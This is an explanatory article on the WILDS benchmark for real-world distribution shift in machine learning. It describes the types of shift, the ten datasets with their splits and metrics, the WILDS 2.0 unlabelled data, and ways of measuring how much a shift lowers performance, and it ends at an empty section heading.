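# WILDS and the problem of controlling the degree of real-world distribution shift

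## Distribution shift and the case for testing on real data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it later encounters in testing or use. It often lowers the model's accuracy, sometimes by a lot. WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets, tests models on shifts that arise in practice, such as a move to a new hospital or a new country. Each dataset contains one shift, and its strength depends on the data collected. Testers can't make the shift milder or more severe, which limits what they can conclude from a model's score.

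Pathologists check whether cancer has spread to the lymph nodes by examining thin, stained slices of tissue, and a classifier can do part of this work from scanned slides. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to detect tumours using about 302,000 small image patches from three Dutch hospitals. It correctly classified 93.2% of other patches from those hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from a hospital that had supplied no training data, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers had picked that hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the drop is probably larger than it would be at a typical new hospital.

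The task was the same at every hospital. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals differ in the way staff take the biopsy and cut, stain and scan the tissue. These differences change the pixels in the image but have no bearing on whether the patient has cancer.

The 2021 figures come from a network trained from scratch. Developers have since built pathology foundation models, large networks pre-trained on as many as millions of slides, which generalize much better but are still affected by which hospital a slide came from. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 such models and found robustness deficits in every one. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of that study, a slide's hospital of origin can be predicted from the models' internal features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently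 labelled a malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. This fits the findings of an earlier paper, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025), which traced errors in cancer-type classification to images of other classes from the same medical centre.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training raised every tested model's robustness index by between 0.048 and 0.366. The index measures how far a model's features follow biology rather than the hospital. A higher index is not quite the same as higher accuracy at a new hospital.

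### Domains and mixtures

A distribution, in this context, specifies how often each kind of input $x$ occurs and how likely each label $y$ is for that input. The training data come from the training distribution, and the data used to evaluate the model come from the test distribution. Textbook machine learning assumes that the two distributions are identical, and developers usually make this true by splitting one pool of data at random. Stanford AI Lab points out in its 2021 account of WILDS that this assumption often fails in deployment.

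An evaluation is in-distribution (ID) when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. In the tumour example, ID accuracy is 93.2% and OOD accuracy is 70.3%. A domain is a labelled source of data, which is a hospital in this example but can also be a camera, country, year or user.

The network in the example came from standard training, which the field calls empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given $n$ training examples and a loss $\ell$ that penalizes wrong predictions, ERM looks for the model $f$ that minimizes the average

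$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

This formula doesn't include domains, so a hospital that supplies half of the patches gets half the weight in the average. If a certain tint is correlated with tumours at the training hospitals, relying on the tint lowers the loss just as well as relying on the shape of the cells. A link like this, which holds in training but can fail elsewhere, is called a spurious correlation.

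Koh and colleagues describe both of the settings in WILDS with one piece of notation. Suppose there are $D$ domains, and each domain $d$ has its own fixed distribution $P_d$. The training and test distributions are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d^{\text{test}}P_d.$$

The weights $q_d$ are the shares of the domains and sum to one. The training domains are those with $q_d^{\text{train}}>0$, and the test domains are those with $q_d^{\text{test}}>0$. Since each $P_d$ stays fixed, every shift in this framework is a change in the weights.

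In domain generalization, the training and test domains do not overlap, so the model must perform well on domains it did not see in training. The tumour example is of this type, because the model is trained on data from three hospitals and tested only on data from another. Researchers usually report the average error on the new domains.

A subpopulation shift occurs when every test domain also occurs in training and only the proportions change. Koh and colleagues illustrate it with a model that identifies land use from satellite images, which was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. On a test set with only these two regions, the same model's overall accuracy would be about 53% if nine images in ten came from the Americas, and about 44% if half did. For this reason testers usually score subpopulation shifts on the worst domain. If the model's error on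 domain $d$ is $e_d$, its overall test error is the weighted average $\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}e_d$, which cannot exceed the error on the worst domain, whatever the proportions.

Some problems fall between the two settings. For example, the training data may include very few examples from a test domain. The full satellite task combines the two settings, because its test images come from later years than its training images but from the same regions.

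The notation also shows which shifts will be easy to control. A tester with enough data can change the domain proportions gradually. A shift to a new hospital is harder to control, because the hospital's weight goes from zero in training to one in testing, and the equations don't specify how far its $P_d$ is from those of the training hospitals.

### What changes between two domains

Domain generalization and subpopulation shift describe which domains appear where. An older vocabulary describes what differs between the distributions themselves. It starts from two ways of factoring the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

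$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the rule $P(y\mid x)$ that links an input to its label stays the same. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of scanning the same slides with two scanners, which changes the colours but not the diagnoses.

In label shift, the frequencies of the labels $P(y)$ change, while the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with pneumonia. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but more patients have it, so the chance that a given X-ray indicates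 pneumonia has changed. Suppose a finding is 100 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that finding has a 9% chance of pneumonia when 0.1% of all patients have the disease, and an 84% chance when 5% do. A detector still calibrated to the August rate will underestimate that chance, which is why Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true January rate is above 5%.

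Concept shift is a change in the rule $P(y\mid x)$. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) adds the condition that $P(x)$ stays fixed, which keeps the term separate from label shift; other authors use it more loosely. In survival prediction, an example Jahanifar and colleagues mention, two groups of patients can look identical at the outset but live for different lengths of time because their hospitals treat them differently, which even careful work with the images would not reveal.

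Which type of shift dominates depends on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) argues that covariate shift dominates in computer vision, where people label pictures consistently, and that changes in $P(y\mid x)$ dominate in tabular data, where unrecorded variables affect the outcome. WILDS contains mixtures of these types. The lighting, the background and the animals that walk past all differ between wildlife cameras. For the tumour task, however, Koh and colleagues balanced tumour and normal patches in every split, which rules out a shift in label frequencies.

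Jahanifar and colleagues call their own version of this scheme a theoretical abstraction that real cases may not fit. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a form of shift in which covariate and label shift occur one after the other. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift fails when some test inputs could never have occurred in training. The definition compares the training and test rules for labelling the same input. If a new scanner produces colours that never appeared at any training hospital, the training distribution has no rule for those images, and the comparison can give any result. Chen and Xia propose comparing each input with its near neighbours in the other distribution instead. Someone who tests a model on real data may therefore be unable to say how much of a drop in performance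 is due to covariate shift without first choosing a definition.

### Shifts made to order and shifts as found

Researchers have two broad ways to obtain a shift for testing, and the first is to create one artificially. ImageNet-C adds noise and other corruptions to ordinary photographs, Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits, and Waterbirds places objects on altered backgrounds. Synthetic shifts isolate one factor, and the experimenter can often set its strength exactly. But the shifts that occur in deployment may look nothing like them, and robustness to one kind of shift need not carry over to another.

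Researchers can also find a shift in data that already come from different places or times. These natural shifts are more realistic than synthetic ones, but they combine several changes whose sizes nobody chose. Between two hospitals, for example, the tissue stain, the scanner and the patients may all differ.

A shift is natural in this sense if the split between training and test data could plausibly come up in use, so real images alone are not enough. Koh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested only at night. Every photograph could be genuine, but any sensible team would have put night scenes in the training set. Koh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to benchmarks that train models on cartoons and test them on photographs.

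The degree of shift is the strength of a given kind of shift. For some shifts it is a number, such as the amount of blur in an image or the share of patients with pneumonia. For others we may only be able to rank the degrees, as with photographs taken one, five and ten years after the training data. When the shift is between hospitals, there is no obvious order.

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested models on shifts whose degree they could adjust. They altered pathology images in eleven ways, raised the permitted strength of each alteration step by step, and at every step searched for the version that most harmed a model's performance. This gives a curve of performance against strength, which they summarize by its average height, where 1 is perfect. Across twelve foundation models and two older networks, noise, brightness changes and image compression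 lowered the average to about 0.4–0.6, while blur, rotation and similar changes left it at about 0.8–1.0. Yajnik and colleagues acknowledge the usual weakness of such alterations, which is that they do not reproduce the broader differences between scanners, staining practices and patient populations.

A tester has good reasons to want a curve like that for a natural shift. A model is rarely used in the place where it was tested, and the data there may be closer to the training data than the test data was, or further away. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a classifier needs to know how much change the classifier tolerates before its accuracy becomes unacceptable, which a single score does not show. A single score is also not enough to compare methods, because a method that wins under a severe shift could lose under a mild one. A tester also wants to know what caused a change in performance.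 Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, complain that evaluations in pathology rarely tie such a change to a specific, measurable property of the stain. Their protocol simulates variation in the standard tissue stain towards known targets, so that the tester knows what changed.

The tumour dataset tests the model at only two unfamiliar hospitals, too few to show how accuracy changes with the degree of shift. The same training gave 70.3% accuracy at one and 84.9% at the other, which Koh and colleagues used to choose between versions of the model. Part of the gap arises because they kept whichever version did best at that second hospital. Still, the two results are very different, and they aren't enough to predict how the model would do at a third hospital.

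### Where WILDS came from

Twenty-three researchers created WILDS. Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa of Stanford University were equal first authors, with co-authors from eight other institutions, including UC Berkeley, Cornell, the French agricultural institute INRAE and the biotechnology company Recursion. They presented it in July 2021 at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The team worked with specialists in each field to choose and adapt the datasets, most of which already existed, and often changed how the data was split into training and test sets. They also released software that loads the data and scores models in a standard way.

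WILDS set three conditions for including a dataset. One was real-world relevance, which meant that experts in the field had to judge that the data split and the scoring reflected an actual use.

WILDS also required standard training to perform substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution, which ruled out many candidates. In a driving dataset with shifts in weather, time and location, there was no substantial drop in recognizing which objects were present. Several shifts in product and restaurant reviews lowered performance only modestly. In records of police stops in New York, accuracy differed widely between racial groups and locations, but training specifically on the worst-served ones did not narrow the differences, so the shift could not be the cause. WILDS excluded all of these. The requirement makes sense for a benchmark meant to encourage better methods, since a shift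 that does no harm leaves nothing to fix. But it also makes the average drop across WILDS a poor estimate of how much real shifts hurt performance in general, because the harmless ones are missing.

The remaining condition was what Koh and colleagues call potential leverage. No model can cope with an arbitrary change, so the training data had to contain something from which a better method could learn. In practice this meant several training domains, with labels that identify them. A network trained on slides from three hospitals has at least some evidence that stain colour can vary without changing whether tissue is a tumour. Abrupt concept shifts are hard to reconcile with this condition, because if a clinic changes how it carries out a procedure, earlier records may contain no sign of the change. The team also left out a genomics dataset, partly because no model they trained could handle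 all of its cell types at once, even with every type in the training data. Nobody set the strength of the shifts in WILDS, but the selection loosely bounded it on both sides by keeping shifts that hurt standard training and leaving out those that seemed to give a better method nothing to learn from.

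## Choosing a task: the ten WILDS datasets

The ten datasets that met these conditions contain photographs, satellite images, microscope images, molecules, text and computer code. The number of unfamiliar domains in the test set ranges from one hospital in the tumour dataset to 43,793 groups of molecules in the chemistry dataset.

Examples from the same domain tend to resemble each other, so even a very large test set can hold little information about new domains. Suppose a test set has $K$ independent domains with $n$ examples in each. If accuracy varies between domains with variance $\sigma_B^2$, and each example adds sampling variance $\sigma_W^2$, the variance of the average accuracy is

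$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{Kn}.$$

Adding examples from the same domains shrinks only the term that contains $\sigma_W^2$. That term is already tiny in the tumour dataset, where an accuracy of 70% on the 85,054 test patches would have a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points if the patches were independent. But all the patches come from one hospital ($K=1$), so the test set can't be used to estimate $\sigma_B$, which is how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

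The table below shows how Koh and colleagues divided the five datasets that involve hospitals, cameras and geography. Testers choose a model's settings using the OOD validation set, which comes from different domains than the OOD test set, so they don't tune the model on the test domains. The ID sets come from the training domains. PovertyMap has five alternative splits, and its row shows one of them, with counts from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), which introduced WILDS 2.0.

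| Dataset | Training | ID validation | ID test | OOD validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 302,436 patches, 3 hospitals | 33,560 | none | 34,904, 1 hospital | 85,054, 1 hospital |
| iWildCam | 129,809 photos, 243 cameras | 7,314 | 8,154 | 14,961, 32 cameras | 42,791, 48 cameras |
| FMoW | 76,863 images, 2002–2012 | 11,483 | 11,327 | 19,915, 2013–2015 | 22,108, 2016–2017 |
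| PovertyMap | 9,797 images, 13 countries | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,909, 5 countries | 3,963, 5 countries |
| GlobalWheat | 2,943 images, 18 sessions | 357 | 357 | 1,424, 8 sessions | 1,434, 21 sessions |

### Tumours at a new hospital: Camelyon17

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from the opening example, is named after the competition that supplied the slides. Each input is a 96-by-96-pixel patch, labelled positive if pathologists marked any tumour in its central 32-by-32 region. The 455,954 patches come from only 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals.

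The ID validation patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so neither the slides nor the hospitals are new to the model. The dataset has no ID test set because Koh and colleagues could not think of a practical situation in which someone would have labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches.

The metric for Camelyon17 is average accuracy, which is informative because the dataset is evenly split between tumour and normal patches. Sagawa and colleagues estimate that about 95% of patches on whole slides are normal, so a model that always predicted "normal" would score about 95% there but 50% on Camelyon17. Because of this difference, a Camelyon17 score is not the accuracy a hospital would see if it ran the model across entire slides.

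Earlier research on similar slides suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. This makes Camelyon17 a fairly focused test of robustness to changes in staining, at least compared with other natural shifts.

### Animals in front of a new camera: iWildCam

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a burst of photos when heat or motion triggers them. iWildCam contains 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps in several countries, all provided by the Wildlife Conservation Society. The model must assign each photo to one of 182 classes, including "empty", which accounts for about a third of the photos.

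A camera trap photographs the same scene for months. The animals that live nearby appear repeatedly against the same background, so a network can learn to associate a species with that background. Another camera has a different scene, angle and mix of animals, so the inputs and the label frequencies shift together.

Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the training, validation and test sets at random, so the 48 test cameras are a fair sample of the collection that supplied the training cameras. A model's score on them estimates how it would do at a typical new camera of this kind. Camelyon17 can't provide a similar estimate, because its test hospital was chosen deliberately. But the number of photos per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194, so a few busy cameras can dominate the score.

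The metric is the macro F1 score. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of the photos assigned to that class that really belong to it, and recall $R$ is the share of the photos in that class that the model finds. The F1 score combines them as

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average of this score over the classes. A species with ten photos counts as much as one with ten thousand. Koh and colleagues chose it because endangered species are rare in the data and are often the most important ones to monitor, while average accuracy depends mostly on common animals and empty frames.

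Macro F1 averages over only the classes present in a given split, and the splits don't all contain the same rare species, so part of the difference between two splits' scores can come from which species they contain. The labels also contain errors, since some ecologists give every photo in a burst the same label, including frames taken after the animal has left.

### Land use in later years: FMoW

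In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), each input is a colour satellite image, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and the label is one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. Each domain combines a year with one of five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania). The images cover 16 years, so there are 80 domains.

The training images date from before 2013, and the test images from 2016 and 2017. Both sets cover all five regions but show different locations, so a model can't succeed by memorizing what is at a particular location.

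The metric is accuracy in the worst region. A failure in Africa or Oceania would barely lower overall accuracy, because these regions supply far fewer images than the others.

Construction changes what the images show between the training and test years, and the satellites taking them change too. The WorldView-3 satellite, for example, began operating in 2014, after the last training image. Koh and colleagues looked for a sudden fall in performance when it arrived but found a gradual decline over the years, which suggests other causes. The mix of land uses also differs between regions. African images show many more single-unit homes and fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere.

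FMoW is the only dataset in WILDS whose standard split follows time, so its domains have a natural order. But the test set covers just two consecutive years, too few to show a trend in performance over time. The worst-region score can depend on even less data, in practice just one region in those two years.

### Wealth in unseen countries: PovertyMap

Governments and aid organizations need to know where poor people live, but household surveys are expensive. In most African countries, nationally representative surveys are at least four years apart. PovertyMap tests whether a model can learn from countries with surveys and estimate wealth in others from satellite images alone.

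PovertyMap has 19,669 images, one for each surveyed village or urban area, from 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. Seven of the eight channels in each image come from a Landsat satellite, including some outside visible light, and the eighth records the brightness of lights at night. The label is an asset wealth index, a single number that summarizes what households in the area own. Each domain combines a country with a rural or urban classification, for a total of 46.

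In Kenya and Uganda, a metal roof suggests a better-off household and a thatched roof a poorer one, but Koh and colleagues point out that metal roofs may indicate poverty elsewhere. Green fields are also an uncertain sign of wealth, because crop health depends on the climate and on what farmers plant. If the same roof implies a different level of wealth across a border, $P(y\mid x)$ has changed, so PovertyMap may contain concept shift as well as a change in the appearance of the land.

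The metric is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual wealth, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two follow a straight line. Koh and colleagues compute it separately for urban and rural places and keep the lower value. Towns are much richer than the countryside on average, so a model that only told them apart would achieve a respectable overall correlation but be of little help in finding the poorest villages. Adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, so a model can score well and still be wrong about how rich an area is in absolute terms.

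Because the dataset is small, Koh and colleagues average results over five splits, each with a different set of four or five test countries. Together the splits cover up to 23 test countries. Results vary more between splits than between training runs on the same split, partly because the test countries in some splits are more similar to the training countries than those in others.

### Wheat in unseen countries: GlobalWheat

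Plant breeders count wheat heads, the spikes that hold the grain, to compare varieties. GlobalWheat has 6,515 overhead photos of wheat fields from 12 countries, with about 275,000 heads marked. The model must draw a box around each head. The 47 domains are acquisition sessions, each a set of photos taken at one place and time with one sensor.

The split is by continent. All 18 training sessions took place in Europe, 13 of them in France. The validation sessions come from Asia and Sudan, and the test sessions from Australia and North America. Wheat varieties, planting density, growth stage, lighting and equipment all vary between sessions.

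A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a true box, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is above 0.5. This is a lenient threshold, because stems and bristles make the exact outline of a head uncertain. The accuracy on an image is

$$\frac{TP}{TP+FN+FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of heads correctly found, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of boxes with no matching head. The score is an average over the images in each session and then over sessions. Test sessions contain between 14 and 200 images, and without the second averaging step the large ones would dominate. Koh and colleagues did not use the worst session, because some fields are simply harder than others.

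GlobalWheat has 21 test sessions, many more than Camelyon17 has test domains, but the effective number of independent domains is probably closer to seven than to 21. The sessions took place at only seven sites in four countries, and sessions at the same site tend to share equipment and wheat varieties. Nine of the sessions were at Gatton in Australia. The three Mexican sessions fall within a single week, and two of the four in Kansas share a date.

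Equipment also changes with location. Eleven of the test sessions, but none of the training sessions, used a sensor mounted on a tractor. A low score at those sites could be due to the tractor, the wheat or both, and the standard split can't separate these causes.

### The other five datasets

The remaining datasets concern laboratory experiments, molecules, online text and code. The counts under "Split" are for the training, OOD validation and OOD test sets, except in CivilComments, where all three sets contain the same groups.

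| Dataset | Input and label | Domain | Split | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of human cells; which of 1,139 genetic treatments they received | Experimental batch | 33 / 4 / 14 batches; 125,510 images in all | Average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Graph of a molecule's atoms and bonds; results of 128 biological tests | Scaffold, a group of molecules with similar structure | 44,930 / 31,361 / 43,793 scaffolds; 437,929 molecules in all | Average precision, averaged over the tests |
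| CivilComments | Online comment; toxic or not | Which of 8 demographic identities it mentions | 269,038 / 45,180 / 133,782 comments | Accuracy on the worst of 16 groups |
| Amazon | Product review; 1 to 5 stars | Reviewer | 1,252 / 1,334 / 1,334 reviewers; 539,502 reviews in all | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Python code; the next token, a word or symbol | GitHub repository | 5,477 / 261 / 2,471 repositories; 150,000 files in all | Accuracy on names of classes and methods |

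For RxRx1, the company Recursion ran the same experimental design in 51 batches. Temperature, humidity and chemical concentration vary slightly between batches despite attempts to control them, and the images change visibly. Nearly every treatment appears in every batch, so label frequencies stay almost constant, which is rare in natural shifts. However, the batches use four cell types, and the rarest has too little training data for Koh and colleagues to score it separately.

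OGB-MolPCBA imitates drug discovery, where chemists want predictions about molecules unlike those they have tested. The training set contains the scaffolds shared by the most molecules, while each scaffold in the test set belongs to only one molecule. Only 1.4% of the labels are positive, so a model that always predicted "no" would have high accuracy. The metric is therefore average precision, which measures how well a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones.

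CivilComments is the only one of the ten datasets with a pure subpopulation shift. Its domains are the identities a comment mentions, not those of its author, and a comment can belong to several at once. Each of the eight identities has two groups, toxic comments and harmless ones. If a model flags harmless comments merely because they mention Muslims, its accuracy on that group falls, even if it catches all the toxic ones.

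The Amazon metric is the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, and it is meant to show whether a model works consistently across people. Each test reviewer supplies only 75 reviews, so individual accuracies vary by chance alone. Koh and colleagues calculate that if a model were equally good for everyone and averaged 71.9%, the reviewer at the 10th percentile would still have an accuracy of about 65.4%.

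Projects in Py150 differ in subject, coding conventions and libraries. Punctuation and keywords make up a large share of the tokens and are much the same in all projects. Programmers mostly use autocomplete for the names of classes and methods, so the metric covers only those names.

The published counts of reviewers in Amazon, where each reviewer is a domain, conflict. The overview in *WILDS* gives 2,586, but the main text gives 5,008 for the training set alone. The appendix lists 1,252 for training and 1,334 each for validation and testing, a total of 3,920, which Sagawa and colleagues also use. The size of the test set supports the appendix, since 1,334 reviewers with 75 reviews each make exactly the 100,050 reviews it contains. The overview's 2,586 is the sum of 1,252 and 1,334, so it probably leaves out either the validation set or the test set.

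The overview also lists 523,846 images for FMoW, which is the size of the source collection; the splits contain 141,696. It lists 8,421 repositories for Py150, but the splits add up to 8,209, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Unlabelled data in WILDS 2.0

Labelling data is often more expensive than collecting it. A hospital accumulates slides in its normal work, but a pathologist has to spend hours marking the tumours. WILDS 2.0 therefore adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. Sagawa and colleagues left out Py150 because its labels are the next tokens in the code, so all code is already labelled. They left out RxRx1 because researchers don't usually have unlabelled images for that task.

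The new examples come from up to four kinds of domain: training domains, validation domains, test domains and extra domains with no labelled data. Which kinds a dataset includes depends on what someone in that field could realistically obtain.

| Dataset | Unlabelled examples | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 2,999,307 | The same five hospitals, 90 more slides from each |
| iWildCam | 819,120 | 3,215 extra cameras |
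| FMoW | 340,469 | Training, validation and test years |
| PovertyMap | 261,396 | The same 23 countries |
| GlobalWheat | 59,439 | Labelled sessions and 53 extra ones |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 5,000,000 | Training, validation and test scaffolds |
| CivilComments | 1,551,515 | Extra comments without identity labels |
| Amazon | 3,462,668 | Validation and test reviewers and 21,694 extra ones |

Using unlabelled data from the test domains changes the task. A model that trains on unlabelled slides from the test hospital is no longer generalizing to a hospital it has never seen. Researchers call this unsupervised domain adaptation, and it matches the situation of a hospital that collects its own slides before installing a classifier. Using unlabelled data from extra domains keeps the original task, because the model still hasn't seen the test domains, such as the test cameras in iWildCam. Sagawa and colleagues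 ask researchers to state which unlabelled data they used, and a reader comparing two results needs to check this.

None of the unlabelled examples appear in the labelled test sets. In FMoW, the unlabelled images from later years may show places in the training set, but never places in the labelled validation or test sets for those years. In Camelyon17, half of the labelled patches contain tumour, but Sagawa and colleagues sampled the unlabelled patches at random, so they expect only about 5% of those to contain any. A method that tries to make the two sets look alike has to cope with this label shift as well as the change of hospital.

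Version 2.0 did not change the labelled data or the metrics. According to the WILDS project site, earlier results therefore remain directly comparable with new ones.

### The software and its current state

The free Python package WILDS downloads the datasets, applies the standard splits and computes the official metrics. Each example comes with metadata, such as the camera that took a photo, and users can group examples by any of these fields. By default, the loader that samples by group gives every group the same chance of selection, so small groups get more weight than they would in ordinary training. Switching from the standard loader to this one therefore changes the training method, even if the algorithm has the same name.

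The package is now at version 2.0.1. Its maintainers have moved most of the data from CodaLab, the original host, to Hugging Face, with the same contents and splits. Some installed copies still point to CodaLab, so their users have to install newer code from the project's repository or download the archives by hand. The public leaderboard is no longer actively maintained, so anyone looking for the best current result on a dataset has to search the literature and check that each paper followed the same rules.

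Most of the datasets need only modest equipment. The labelled downloads range from 0.04 GB for OGB-MolPCBA to 53.9 GB for FMoW, and one run of standard training takes between 2 and 15 hours on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017. The unlabelled images take up much more space, with 172.7 GB for PovertyMap alone.

### Matching a dataset to a question

The table below pairs each dataset with the question it suits best and gives the number of unfamiliar domains in its test set.

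| Question | Dataset | Unfamiliar test domains |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model cope with another hospital's staining? | Camelyon17 | 1 hospital |
| How well does a model work at a typical new site? | iWildCam | 48 cameras |
| Does a model stay accurate in later years, in every region? | FMoW | 2 consecutive years, in 5 familiar regions |
| Do estimates carry over to a new country? | PovertyMap | 4 or 5 countries per split, up to 23 in all |
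| What happens when place, crop and equipment all change? | GlobalWheat | 21 sessions at 7 sites |
| Do small changes in laboratory conditions matter? | RxRx1 | 14 batches |
| Do predictions extend to new chemical structures? | OGB-MolPCBA | 43,793 scaffolds of one molecule each |
| Does a model treat comments about different groups equally? | CivilComments | None; 16 overlapping groups |
| Does a model work for nearly every new user? | Amazon | 1,334 reviewers |
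| Does a model work on new software projects? | Py150 | 2,471 repositories |

iWildCam, Amazon and Py150 are the strongest choices for estimating average performance in new domains, because they have many test domains and the domains were assigned to splits largely at random. The 48 test cameras in iWildCam may represent fewer than 48 independent sites, since neighbouring cameras may share animals and vegetation.

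A tester who wants to compare individual domains needs enough examples in each one. RxRx1 has plenty, with about 2,460 images per test batch. Amazon has many more domains, but each is a reviewer with 75 reviews, so a model's accuracy on one reviewer has a standard error of about five percentage points. Such comparisons are impossible on OGB-MolPCBA because each test domain has one molecule, too few for a meaningful accuracy.

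Camelyon17 is popular partly because it is quick to train on and easy to explain. But its results vary so much with the random seed that Koh and colleagues require ten training runs instead of the usual three. The package's maintainers advise against developing a method on this dataset alone. Using it together with iWildCam would at least show whether an improvement extends beyond one hospital's slides.

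FMoW is the natural starting point for studying the degree of shift because its years have an order. Photos in iWildCam, reviews in Amazon and surveys in PovertyMap also have dates, so a tester could build other time-based splits from them, but the results would not be comparable with published scores. CivilComments is poorly suited to time-based splits because most of its comments were written within about a year.

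## Measuring the drop caused by a shift

The simplest way to measure the drop is to score a model on held-out examples from its training domains, score it again on the test domains, and subtract. This requires training only one model. But the test domains may be harder for any model, even one trained on them, so the difference can include that difficulty as well as the effect of the shift.

Koh and colleagues use wheat to illustrate the problem. Growers in some regions plant more densely, and crowded wheat heads are harder to tell apart. Suppose a detector trained in Europe does worse on densely planted fields in North America. Some of the difference would remain even if the detector had trained on North American fields, so the shift can't have caused that part.

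Let $A(S,T)$ be the score of a model trained on distribution $S$ and evaluated on distribution $T$. The simple difference then has two parts:

$$A(\text{train},\text{train})-A(\text{train},\text{test})=\underbrace{A(\text{train},\text{train})-A(\text{test},\text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{A(\text{test},\text{test})-A(\text{train},\text{test})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}.$$

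Comparing two models on the same evaluation data measures the effect of the shift, since hard examples lower both models' scores. Simply subtracting out-of-distribution performance from in-distribution performance can exaggerate or hide the harm, because either evaluation set can be the harder one.

Subtracting a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data can hide the harm a shift causes. In one experiment, Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews in four product categories, including books and electronics. It scored 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, which it had not seen. A model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on clothing, so the shift had lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. Subtraction showed a drop of only 0.2 points because clothing ratings are easier to predict.

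### Five in-distribution comparisons

Testers usually agree on the OOD score, which comes from training a model on the training domains and evaluating it on the test domains. The hard part is choosing an ID score to compare it with. Koh and colleagues describe five options.

| Comparison | The ID model trains on | The ID score comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test domains | Test domains | Needs a second large labelled training set |
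| Mixed-to-test | Training and test domains | Test domains | The ID score may be too low |
| Train-to-train | Training domains | Training domains | Ignores differences in difficulty |
| Average | The usual training set | All groups together | The worst group may simply be the hardest |
| Random split | A random sample of all the data | Another random sample | Ignores differences in difficulty |

The test-to-test comparison measures the effect of the shift as the equation defines it. The tester trains a second model on labelled data from the test domains and scores both models on the same held-out examples. The second training set has to be as large as the original, because a smaller one will probably produce a weaker model and make the shift look less harmful than it is. Koh and colleagues did not use this comparison for any of the ten WILDS datasets, because the training domains contain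 most of the data.

Mixed-to-test needs less data. The tester moves part of the test set into the training set and removes the same number of ordinary training examples. After retraining, the tester compares the new model with the original on the rest of the test set. The new model has to fit both sets of domains, so it may do worse than a model specialized for the test domains, and the measured gap may be too small. Mixed-to-test also shows whether one model can handle both sets of domains. If a model trained on both can't, a better training method is unlikely to fix the problem.

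The train-to-train comparison is the simple subtraction described above. It is reasonable when a dataset has many domains and the test domains are chosen at random, as with the cameras in iWildCam and the repositories in Py150, because the test domains should then be about as hard as the training domains. The comparison is much less reliable when the test set contains a single hospital or a different continent.

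For subpopulation shifts, testers can compare a model's average score with its score on the worst group. This requires no extra training and works even when the groups are too small to train on separately. But a group can have the worst score because its examples are ambiguous or its labels are inconsistent, in which case more training data from that group might not help.

A random split pools all the data and divides it without regard to domain. Koh and colleagues used one for OGB-MolPCBA because each test scaffold has only one molecule and so can't be divided between the training and test sets. Many molecules in the random test set are also the only ones with their scaffold, so part of this ID test is actually OOD. Koh and colleagues therefore think the comparison probably understates the gap.

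The gap also depends on which validation data is used to select the model. Koh and colleagues chose settings on the OOD validation set and used them for the ID scores too, which they say makes the gaps slightly too small. The effect was much larger on Camelyon17, where selecting on ID validation data instead raised ID accuracy from 93.2% to 98.7% and lowered OOD accuracy from 70.3% to 65.8%, widening the gap from 22.9 to 32.9 points.

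### The 2021 results for standard training

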